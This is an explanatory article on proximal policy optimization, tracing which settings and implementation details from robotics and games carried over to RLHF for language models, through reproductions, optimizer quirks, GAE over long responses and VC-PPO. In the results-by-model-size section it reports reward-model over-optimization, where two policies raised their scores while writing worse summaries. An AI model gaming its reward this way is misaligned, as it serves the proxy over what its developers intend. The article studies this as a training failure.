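# Which PPO Practices from Games and Robotics Carried Over to Language-Model RLHF

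## PPO and text generation as a reinforcement learning problem

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games. From 2019 researchers used PPO to train language models on human judgments of their output, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also kept settings and practices that had worked for robots and games (together, control). How well each of these suits text depends on how closely writing a response resembles moving a robot, which is easiest to judge when both problems are written in the same notation.

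### States, actions and rewards

Hopper, one of the tasks Schulman and colleagues used to test PPO, is a simulated one-legged robot. At each time step $t$, the robot is in a state $s_t$, roughly the positions and velocities of its parts, and takes an action $a_t$, a torque at each of its three joints. A physics engine then computes the next state and a reward $r_t$, which increases with the robot's forward speed. The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is a neural network with weights $\theta$ that turns a state into a probability distribution over actions. For Hopper, the network had only two hidden layers of 64 units each, and it output the mean of a Gaussian distribution from which the program drew the action. An episode runs until the robot falls or time runs out, and one sampled episode is called a rollout.

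The quantity to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a tutorial page with reference code, sets it to 0.99 by default, so a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

The value function $V(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ if the agent keeps following its current policy. Nobody can compute it exactly for a robot, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict it. $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the advantage is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If Hopper averages 200 points from a certain stance and 210 after a certain push from that stance, the push has an advantage of +10.

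A language model fits the same scheme, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The policy is the language model itself, which already assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Appending the chosen token to the text gives the next state. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit, and the reward typically comes only then.

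Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model succeeds 30% of the time. The value of the starting state is then 0.3. After the model correctly writes that ten sixes are 60 and seven sixes are 42, the value might rise to 0.9. Without discounting or intermediate rewards, a token's advantage is the change in value it causes, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, so the advantages of the tokens in those steps would add up to 0.6. A token that got the addition wrong would have a large negative advantage.

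### The policy gradient and the baseline

PPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which adjust $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected total reward $J(\theta)$. The obstacle is that nobody can differentiate through a physics engine or a human rater. The way round it, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full, starts from the identity $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$. The probability of a rollout is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, and the transition terms in that sum do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. An action also has no effect on rewards that came before it. What remains, without discounting, is

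$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

To apply the formula, we sample some rollouts, then raise the log-probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. This does not require a model of the environment.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because a handful of rollouts can turn out well or badly by luck. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the return. This leaves the expected gradient alone as long as the baseline does not depend on the action, since for any state

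$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so pushing all of them up by the same amount achieves nothing.

Subtracting a baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy, as a small example shows. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, controlled by a single parameter, so that the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the second. The first answer earns a reward of 11 and the second earns 10. Without a baseline, a single sample gives a gradient estimate of either +5.5 or −5, and only the average over many samples, +0.25, reliably favors the better answer. With a baseline of 10.5, either sample gives exactly +0.25.

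The usual baseline in control is the critic's prediction of $V(s_t)$, which is subtracted from the return to estimate the advantage. When the critic is used only as a baseline, poor predictions increase the variance of the gradient estimate without biasing it. They can bias the estimate if they also replace part of the return, as they do in generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method PPO normally uses to compute advantages.

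### The clipped objective

The formula above holds for data from the current policy. After one update the policy has changed and the rollouts are, strictly, out of date. Throwing them away is wasteful, yet Schulman and colleagues observed that taking many steps on the same data often produced destructively large changes to the policy. PPO is their compromise. It corrects for the mismatch with the probability ratio

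$$\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_\text{old}(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_\text{old}$ is the policy that produced the data, and then limits how much the optimizer can gain by moving that ratio away from 1:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right].$$

Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 10%, and $\epsilon$ has its common setting of 0.2. If the action's advantage is positive, the objective improves as the probability rises to 12% and is flat beyond that, so the gradient vanishes. If the advantage is negative, the objective improves as the probability falls to 8% and is flat below that. The outer minimum matters when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. For example, if the probability of an action with positive advantage has dropped to 5%, the unclipped term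 applies and the gradient still pushes the probability back up. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability past a limit, but updates driven by other actions can still carry it past. OpenAI warns that the new policy may end up too far from the old one, so its code also stops updating on a batch once the average KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, passes a threshold.

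Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best variant with a KL divergence penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the variant with neither averaged −0.39. Clipping's lead over the penalties is modest given only 21 small runs per setting. The much lower score with neither is stronger evidence that some restraint helps, although the average is negative only because of one task, the half-cheetah.

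In each iteration of PPO, several copies of the environment run in parallel for a fixed number of steps under the current policy, and the program computes an advantage for every step. The optimizer then makes several passes (epochs) over these steps in small batches, improving the clipped objective and training the critic on the returns. Sometimes an entropy bonus is added to keep the policy random. The updated policy becomes $\pi_\text{old}$ for the next iteration.

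### The RLHF pipeline

In RLHF, PPO is the last of three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the version that became the template, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. OpenAI began with GPT-3, a model pretrained to predict internet text, and fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good responses. Next, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a reward model was trained to score the preferred response in each pair higher. Finally, PPO trained the fine-tuned model to write responses that the reward model scored highly, using another 31,000 prompts with no human labels and a cap of about 1,000 tokens per response. A KL penalty at every token discouraged the model from moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. Labelers preferred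 the largest InstructGPT model's output to plain GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, but this figure reflects the whole pipeline, not PPO alone.

The same paper calls its task a "bandit environment", a term for problems with a single decision, because each prompt gets one response and one reward. The term doesn't quite fit a penalty and a critic that both work token by token. Lambert explains that both views are used in practice. Methods with a critic give each token its own advantage, while methods without one compute a single advantage for the response and apply it to every token.

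Two later methods changed parts of this pipeline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline. Training on verifiable rewards, as *Tulu 3* (2024) defines it, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response, for example by comparing its final answer with the known one.

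### Where text departs from control

The shared notation hides large practical differences.

| | Simulated robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random weights | Pretrained, usually also fine-tuned |
| Action | A few joint torques | One of about 100,000 tokens |
| Next state | Computed by a physics engine | The old text plus one token, except after a tool call |
| Reward | At every step | Usually one, at the end |
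| Usual discount factor | 0.99 | 1 |
| Episode length | Up to about 1,000 steps | Tens to tens of thousands of tokens |
| Cost of a step | A pass through a very small network, plus physics | A pass through a network with billions of weights |

Pretraining makes reinforcement learning feasible with a vocabulary as large as a language model's. Llama 3, a model family from Meta, has 128,000 tokens to choose from at each step. Even with 100,000 tokens, a policy that picked at random would produce a particular ten-token answer once in $10^{50}$ attempts, so reinforcement learning from scratch would never produce a reward. Pretraining concentrates the probability on a few plausible continuations, so useful rewards can appear in the first batch. It also gives a bad update more to destroy, because a language model starts with its grammar and most of its knowledge, while a random robot policy has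 no skills to lose.

Transitions are also easier to handle in text generation than in robotics. A robot's learning algorithm has to learn from experience how a torque changes the robot's state. In text generation, the next state is known exactly once the model has chosen a token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. It is therefore possible to return to a saved partial response and sample a different ending. With tool use, transitions remain predictable between tool calls, but a search engine or code interpreter inserts text that the model did not write and could not fully predict. *CriticSearch* (2025), a method for training models that search the web, therefore excludes the returned text from the gradient.

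Rewards are sparser in text generation than in a control task such as Hopper, which rewards forward movement at every step. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the reward model scored only the finished summary, and the discount factor was 1. Leaving aside the KL penalty, every token in a response then has the same return, regardless of how much it contributed to the score. A discount factor of 0.99 would make returns depend on position rather than contribution, leaving the first token of a 1,000-token response with about 0.004% of the final reward. PPO therefore relies on the critic to distinguish good tokens from bad, and *DeepSeekMath* gives the single final reward as a reason why a critic that is accurate at every token may be hard to train.

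How serious that is depends on episode length, which varies far more in text than in control. OpenAI's tutorial code stops a control episode at 1,000 steps. Stiennon and colleagues worked with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, while Lambert gives a range of 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens for answers from reasoning models, which write out long working before they conclude. The policy also affects the length of its own episodes, because an episode ends when it emits the end-of-sequence token.

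Sampling long responses takes a lot of compute. Schulman and colleagues could run a million time steps per robot task because each step needed only a network of a few thousand weights. In RLHF with PPO, the hardware has to hold the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic, which are typically all large language models, and the policy has to generate each response one token at a time. Lambert identifies this generation as the main bottleneck for reasoning models, because one unusually long answer can leave most of the processors idle when training waits for a complete batch.

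## The PPO recipe for control and its first use on language models

The clipped objective is a small part of a working PPO program. Repeating OpenAI's results on robots and games also required its public code, OpenAI Baselines, which included many steps that Schulman and colleagues had not described. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* lists these steps and links each one to the line of code behind it. Thirteen apply to every task, nine to Atari games, nine to robots with continuous actions, five to networks with memory, and one to actions that combine several discrete choices. Some alter the learning algorithm, such as normalizing the advantages within each small batch, while others only prepare the input, such as shrinking the Atari screen to 84 by 84 pixels. In some games the program also presses the fire button at the start of each episode,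 and people at OpenAI and DeepMind reportedly do not know where that step came from.

Such details can have large effects. On the Atari game Breakout, Schulman and colleagues reported a score of about 275. A 2018 revision of the same repository scored 114, and the last revision, from January 2020, scored about 409 in a run reported on the ICLR Blog Track.

### The settings side by side

OpenAI soon applied PPO to much harder control problems. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes Dactyl, a controller for a robot hand that turns an object to a requested orientation. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes simulated agents that learned to play hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps.

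In the same year, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied PPO to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Using a reward model fitted to human comparisons, they trained GPT-2 to continue passages in a positive or descriptive style and to summarize articles. They used the Baselines version of PPO and kept its default values for any setting they did not list. Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarization followed in 2020, and InstructGPT in 2022.

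The table compares the main settings. Lambda is the GAE parameter that sets how much the advantage estimates rely on observed rewards (near 1) versus the critic's predictions (near 0). The entropy coefficient is the weight of the entropy bonus. MuJoCo is the physics simulator used for Hopper and similar robot tasks.

| System | Discount | Lambda | Clip range | Passes over the data | Batch | Entropy coefficient | Policy and critic networks |
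|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines, Atari | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 4 | 1,024 steps | 0.01 | Shared |
| Baselines, MuJoCo | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 10 | 2,048 steps | 0 | Separate |
| Dactyl | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.2 | About 2 | 800,000 steps on each of 8 GPUs | 0.01 | Separate |
| OpenAI Five | About 0.998, rising to 0.9998 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.8 to 2.7 | 1 to 3 million steps | 0.01, falling to 0.001 | Shared |
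| Hide-and-seek | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.2 | Each sample serves at most 4 optimization steps | 3.2 million steps | 0.01 | Separate |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4 | 512 or 1,024 responses | 0 | Shared |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4 | 512 responses | None listed | Separate |
| InstructGPT | 1 | Not stated | 0.2 | 1 | 512 responses | None listed | Separate |

Berner and colleagues give the discount as a time horizon, which grew from 60 to 840 seconds of play. The table converts it at the game's 7.5 decisions per second, taking the horizon to be $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Their batch size is the amount of data used in a single gradient step. For Dactyl, the number of passes is the total size of 60 small batches of 25,600 steps each, divided by the 800,000 steps they were drawn from. The row for Stiennon and colleagues gives the values that Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues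 (2024) used to reproduce that work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They followed the original closely except for the learning rate.

Lambda is 0.95 in every row that has a value for it, and the clip range is 0.2 everywhere except Atari. This agreement is weaker evidence for these values than independent results would be, because all eight rows come from one company and the teams evidently shared settings. Dactyl and hide-and-seek also have the same learning rate (0.0003) and the same number of small batches per optimization step (60). Berner and colleagues write that they set many details of OpenAI Five, even some large ones, "for historical reasons" or after preliminary tests, and they don't claim that their settings were optimal. They changed some settings during its ten months of training, but a second agent that they later trained from scratch did as well without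 those changes.

For text, OpenAI removed the discount and the entropy bonus. Text batches are hard to compare with control batches because one response contains many steps. A batch of 512 summaries, each up to 48 tokens long, contains fewer than 25,000 tokens. That is about 12 times the size of a Baselines robot batch and less than 1% of OpenAI Five's largest, but it includes only 512 reward-model scores.

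### Two ablation studies in control

In 2020 two research groups tried to find out which parts of the recipe mattered for robots. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) compared PPO with its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies directly but takes more computation per update. Besides the clipped objective, which researchers widely credited for PPO's higher scores, the Baselines code for PPO contained at least nine details that OpenAI's TRPO code lacked, including rescaled rewards, clipped value updates, special initial weights and a learning rate that falls during training.

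Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power for a full ablation of those four. They trained two simulated walkers, Humanoid and Walker2d, under all 16 combinations of on and off, with five random seeds each and a search for the best learning rate. The highest scores required every detail except value clipping. They then separated the algorithm from the details by running PPO and TRPO both with and without them, training at least 80 agents for each estimate. The average rewards were:

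| Algorithm | Code-level details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

On Walker2d, standard PPO beat plain TRPO by 501 points, but PPO without the implementation details scored slightly below TRPO. Removing the details cut PPO's lead from 470 points to 99 on Hopper, and from 220 to 88 on Humanoid. So most of PPO's advantage came from code that had little to do with its objective. TRPO with the details scored higher than PPO on Humanoid, but that result is less conclusive because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO, while PPO kept the standard set from Baselines.

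The details also changed how PPO behaved. On Humanoid, the KL divergence between successive policies tended to rise throughout training without the details, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell, even though the objective was the same.

For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google built a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices. They checked that it performed about as well as published PPO when every choice was set as in Baselines, then trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots.

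When the researchers sampled all the choices at random, the agents learned little or nothing, because a single bad value can ruin a run. Varying one choice at a time can mislead, since some choices interact, such as the learning rate and the batch size. So they sorted the choices into eight groups, sampled at random within one group at a time, and held the rest at a competitive configuration close to Baselines. For each value of a choice, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what someone could expect after tuning the rest of the group with 20 random tries. A score was the average reward over the whole training run, so it favored agents that learned quickly.

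PPO's objective did best on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. Andrychowicz and colleagues were most surprised that making the initial weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller, so that a robot's first actions hardly depend on what it observes, raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Baselines already uses small initial weights in that layer, but publications rarely mention it. Other inherited details had little effect, and clipping the value updates lowered scores. Some effects varied by robot. For example, normalizing the critic's targets was crucial on Humanoid but harmful on Walker2d.

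It is unclear how much of this applies to text. Both groups studied only simulated robots, and according to a post on the ICLR Blog Track, such conclusions may not hold even for Atari. The studies also came too late to guide Ziegler and colleagues, who had published their language-model code the year before.

### Reproducing the first language-model version

Shengyi Huang, lead author of the 37-detail catalogue, later led two open reproductions of OpenAI's RLHF work. The earlier one, Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), rewrote the 2019 TensorFlow code of Ziegler and colleagues in PyTorch. The original code, which the team ran for comparison, ran on only one configuration of eight GPUs, which a single cloud provider offered. Part of OpenAI's dataset had disappeared or become corrupted, so the team substituted similar text.

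That code keeps much of the control recipe. It computes advantages with GAE, normalizes them within each minibatch, clips the value updates as Baselines does, and lowers the learning rate to zero over training. Ziegler and colleagues added some parts for text, chiefly the per-token KL penalty. Their episodes were very short, with the model reading 64 tokens and writing exactly 24. The program then cut the response at the first period from the 16th token onward and gave a fixed score of −1 to any response with no period there.

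Another change was to turn off dropout, a common training technique that disables a random part of the network on each pass. Huang and colleagues explain that PPO needs this because, with dropout on, the same token gets a slightly different probability on each pass. The probability ratio would then differ from 1 before the policy had changed, and the KL penalty would be unreliable.

On the style tasks, the Hugging Face version's learning curves were nearly identical to the original code's. On the summarization task, one run took almost four days and cost roughly $3,000, at about $31 an hour for the machine. The reward rose, but the model overfitted, and the team struggled to reproduce the "smart copier" behavior that Ziegler and colleagues had reported.

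### The epsilon setting in Adam

While matching the curves, the Hugging Face team found a difference in Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam tracks a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients still move a useful distance. A small constant in the denominator, epsilon, prevents huge steps when the gradients are close to zero. In both libraries the update to a weight $\theta$ at step $t$ has the form

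$$\Delta\theta_t = -\alpha\, \hat{m}_t\, \frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t} + c_t},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\hat{m}_t$ is the average gradient (corrected for having started at zero), $v_t$ is the average squared gradient, and $\beta_2$, usually 0.999, controls how slowly $v_t$ changes. The libraries differ in $c_t$. In TensorFlow it is simply $\epsilon$. In PyTorch it is $\epsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$, which is about 3% of $\epsilon$ at the first step and 80% after a thousand.

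With the same epsilon, early updates can therefore be larger in PyTorch than in TensorFlow. Suppose epsilon is 0.00001, the value in Baselines, and a weight's first gradient is also 0.00001. PyTorch moves the weight by half the learning rate, while TensorFlow moves it by 3% of the learning rate.

To measure the effect on RLHF, the team recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's code and trained on them with each optimizer. After two epochs, PyTorch's Adam had triggered clipping on 2.0% of the data, 4.4 times the 0.46% with TensorFlow's Adam. The approximate KL divergence from the starting policy was also about 6 times as large with PyTorch's Adam. One token had become 1.8 times as likely as before, while no token became more than about 1.2 times as likely with TensorFlow's Adam. A TensorFlow-style Adam written for PyTorch brought all these figures close to those from TensorFlow's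 Adam.

These measurements come from the very start of training, and for the smallest GPT-2 model the two optimizers ended with roughly similar performance. For the larger GPT-2 XL, the early updates were more aggressive, and the KL divergence reached 17.5 in one run on the sentiment task. Epsilon thus affected the first updates of a language model, although Andrychowicz and colleagues had found no difference between its values in control. Baselines hard-codes the value, and Schulman and colleagues never mentioned it.

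### Results by model size

The second reproduction, by Huang and colleagues, covered Stiennon and colleagues' later system for summarizing Reddit posts. They trained openly available Pythia language models at three sizes, with four random seeds each. They used one learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, whereas OpenAI had tuned the rate separately for each. GPT-3.5 then judged the summaries against human-written ones.

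| Model size | Reward model's accuracy on human preferences | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | Summaries after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 63% | About 40% | Two of four runs won under 20% of comparisons |
| 2.8 billion | 67% | 73% | Better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model |
| 6.9 billion | 69% | 77% | Also better than OpenAI's model; the best run won nearly 80% |

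The two failed runs are examples of over-optimization, in which a policy raises its score from the reward model while its output gets worse. Both reached a higher total reward than the other runs of that size, even after subtracting the KL penalty. Some of their summaries ran dozens of words together without spaces. PPO may not be to blame. The smallest reward model disagreed with GPT-3.5 more often than it agreed, so a policy that scored well on that reward model could be expected to do poorly when judged by GPT-3.5.

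The models wrote longer summaries after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone, and longer summaries won more often. But PPO still did better when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, so length does not explain the whole improvement.

Both reproductions copied the original as closely as possible, so they confirm that the complete recipe can work on text but offer little evidence about which parts are necessary. Huang and colleagues used older code to fill gaps in the record of the original. For example, they suspected that Stiennon and colleagues had given a fixed score of −1 to summaries that never ended, because Ziegler and colleagues had done something similar. They also kept value clipping, which Andrychowicz and colleagues had found harmful on robots four years earlier, and reported no run without it.

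OpenAI retested some choices on text. For example, Stiennon and colleagues compared shared and separate networks before choosing separate ones. But its three RLHF papers report no such comparison for lambda, the clip range or most of the normalization steps, and the values match those in Baselines. Huang and colleagues tested one step from the 2019 code, dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each batch. The resulting summaries won less often with GPT-3.5 as the judge, but they were also shorter, and among summaries of similar length the step made little difference.

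## Generalized advantage estimation over long responses

When OpenAI moved PPO from robots to text, it removed the discount but kept lambda, the other parameter of GAE, at 0.95. That worked for summaries of a few dozen tokens, but PPO with the same lambda collapsed on reasoning tasks with responses of thousands of tokens. Several groups have since changed lambda, the critic's training targets, or the unit of text that counts as one step.

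### From one-step errors to an advantage

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analyzed the method and tested it on simulated walking robots. It starts from the critic's one-step prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ compares the critic's prediction of the return before an action with the reward that followed plus its prediction afterward. If the critic is exactly right, the average of $\delta_t$ is the action's advantage. But if the critic overestimates the value of the next state, the action that led there gets too much credit.

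Waiting longer before consulting the critic reduces this problem. When we add up $k$ consecutive errors, discounting each one, the predictions in between cancel:

$$A_t^{(k)} = \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i}.$$

If $k$ reaches the end of the episode, the later prediction drops out and the estimate is the observed return minus the baseline. This estimate is unbiased however poor the critic is, but it varies widely between rollouts because it includes the randomness of every later action. A small $k$ removes most of this noise but makes the estimate depend on the critic. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider bias the worse problem because more data averages out noise, while a biased gradient can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

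GAE takes a weighted average of all these estimates, giving the $k$-step one a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. The average simplifies to

$$A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With lambda at 0, only the first error counts. With lambda at 1, the sum is the full return minus the baseline.

Suppose a four-token response earns a reward of 1 at the end, with no discounting. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 before the next three.

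| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, lambda 0 | Advantage, lambda 0.95 | Advantage, lambda 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The advantages in the lambda 0 column are also the one-step errors. For the first token at lambda 0.95, the advantage is 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.9025 × 0.4 + 0.857 × 0.2, or about 0.44. PPO makes the second token less likely at lambda 0, because the critic's prediction fell after it, but more likely at lambda 1, because the response succeeded in the end. If the critic is accurate, the token was a mistake from which the response recovered, and lambda 0 handles it better.

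### Discount and lambda in control and in text

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues aim to maximize the undiscounted total reward and treat the discount as only another way to reduce noise. A discount of 0.99 gives little weight to effects more than about $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps away, which is one second of simulated time for their robots. This biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, whereas a lambda below 1 biases it only if the critic is inaccurate. They suggest that this difference is why the best lambda in their experiments was much lower than the best discount.

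On cart-pole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, the best results over 21 random seeds came from discounts of 0.96 to 0.99 and lambdas of 0.92 to 0.99. For a walking biped, the best results over nine seeds came from discounts of 0.99 to 0.995 and lambdas of 0.96 to 0.99. A lambda of 0.96 also worked best for a four-legged robot, but it did no better than a lambda of 1 for a biped getting up from the floor. A lambda of 0 introduced too much bias. The later defaults, a discount of 0.99 and a lambda of 0.95, are therefore close to values that had worked well on robots.

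Those tasks give a reward at every step, so a return adds up hundreds of noisy terms, and cutting off the distant ones can help a lot. With the default settings, GAE gives little weight to errors more than about $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.95) \approx 17$ steps ahead.

In RLHF a discount would shrink the final reward for early tokens, and Yang and colleagues note that a discount of 1 is possible because responses have finite length. Lambda looks safer to keep, because it does not change the return that the critic is supposed to predict. But it does change how much of the observed reward enters each estimate. If $n$ tokens remain, including the current one, and the only reward is a final $R$, GAE with a discount of 1 becomes

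$$A_t = \lambda^{n-1} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \lambda^{k-1} V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t).$$

The weights on $R$ and on the later predictions add up to 1, so whatever weight the reward loses goes to the critic. At lambda 0.95, the reward's weight in the first token's estimate depends heavily on the length of the response:

| Response length | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
|---|---|
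| 4 tokens | 86% |
| 24 tokens, as in Ziegler and colleagues' tasks | 31% |
| 48 tokens, the longest reference summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' work | 9% |
| 1,000 tokens | Less than $10^{-22}$ |

In a 1,000-token response, the reward's contribution to the first token's advantage is so small that adding it to a 32-bit floating-point number close to 1 would leave that number unchanged. About 95% of the weight falls on the critic's predictions for the next 58 tokens, so the advantage hardly depends on whether this particular response succeeded.

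That would be acceptable with an accurate critic. However, many implementations train the critic with the same lambda, as *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes, by adding the GAE advantage to the critic's old prediction and using the sum as the new target. For early tokens, that target also contains almost none of the reward. Information about success or failure then has to move backward through the critic's predictions, a few dozen tokens at a time.

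The 2015 version of GAE did not have this problem. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues trained the critic on the full observed returns (Monte Carlo targets) and used lambda only for the policy. They also tried lambda-weighted targets for the critic and noticed no difference on their robots.

### VC-PPO and the collapse on long reasoning

Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) studied the failure in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available language model, mainly on competition mathematics. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1, with no KL penalty. With the usual RLHF settings, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell too.

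The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not directly favor short responses. Yuan and colleagues plotted advantages against token position and found that earlier tokens had a larger upward bias. They trace this to the critic's initial weights, which RLHF programs commonly copy from the reward model because both networks read text and output a number. But a reward model learns to score only finished responses, and it tends to give lower scores to less complete ones. When it is used as a critic, its predictions therefore rise as the response gets longer, whatever the tokens are. Each rise is a positive one-step error, and GAE adds these errors together. According to the researchers, the policy then learned to favor early tokens and write shorter responses.

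The second problem they identify is that the reward decays at lambda 0.95, which they consider most harmful in the critic's targets. A lambda below 1 also makes those targets depend on the critic's own predictions, so they move as the critic changes, which can make training unstable. At lambda 1, the critic fits only the observed rewards.

Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), has a remedy for each problem. In value pretraining, the researchers freeze the policy, let it generate responses, and train the critic on the observed rewards until its predictions are good enough. They then start PPO from this critic. The other remedy, decoupled GAE, computes advantages twice, with lambda 1 for the critic's targets and a lower lambda, such as 0.95, for the policy. They argue that fitting a critic is a regression problem, which tolerates noisy targets, while noise in the advantages slows the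 policy's learning.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that training the critic with a different lambda from the policy's adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation shows only that the baseline, $V(s_t)$, does not change the gradient on average. When the policy's lambda is below 1, the advantage estimate also includes the critic's predictions for later states, so errors in those predictions can still bias the gradient, as in the 2015 analysis.

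VC-PPO was tested on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and Codeforces programming problems. The table gives results in percent with a context of about 8,000 tokens. All the VC-PPO rows use a pretrained critic with lambda 1.

| Method | AIME, one attempt | AIME, best of 32 attempts | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
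| PPO, lambda 0.95 throughout | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| VC-PPO, policy lambda 0.9 | 34.3 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| VC-PPO, policy lambda 0.95 | 41.3 | 73.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| VC-PPO, policy lambda 0.99 | 41.9 | 76.7 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| VC-PPO, policy lambda 1 | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

The two remedies together raised AIME accuracy from 5.6% to about 42%. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, compares a baseline at 8,000 tokens with VC-PPO at 16,000. At the longer length, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%. VC-PPO and GRPO scored nearly the same on the other two tests, with 48.8% against 49.4% on GPQA and 12.8% against 12.6% on Codeforces. The gain over GRPO was therefore specific to mathematics, which made up most of the training data.

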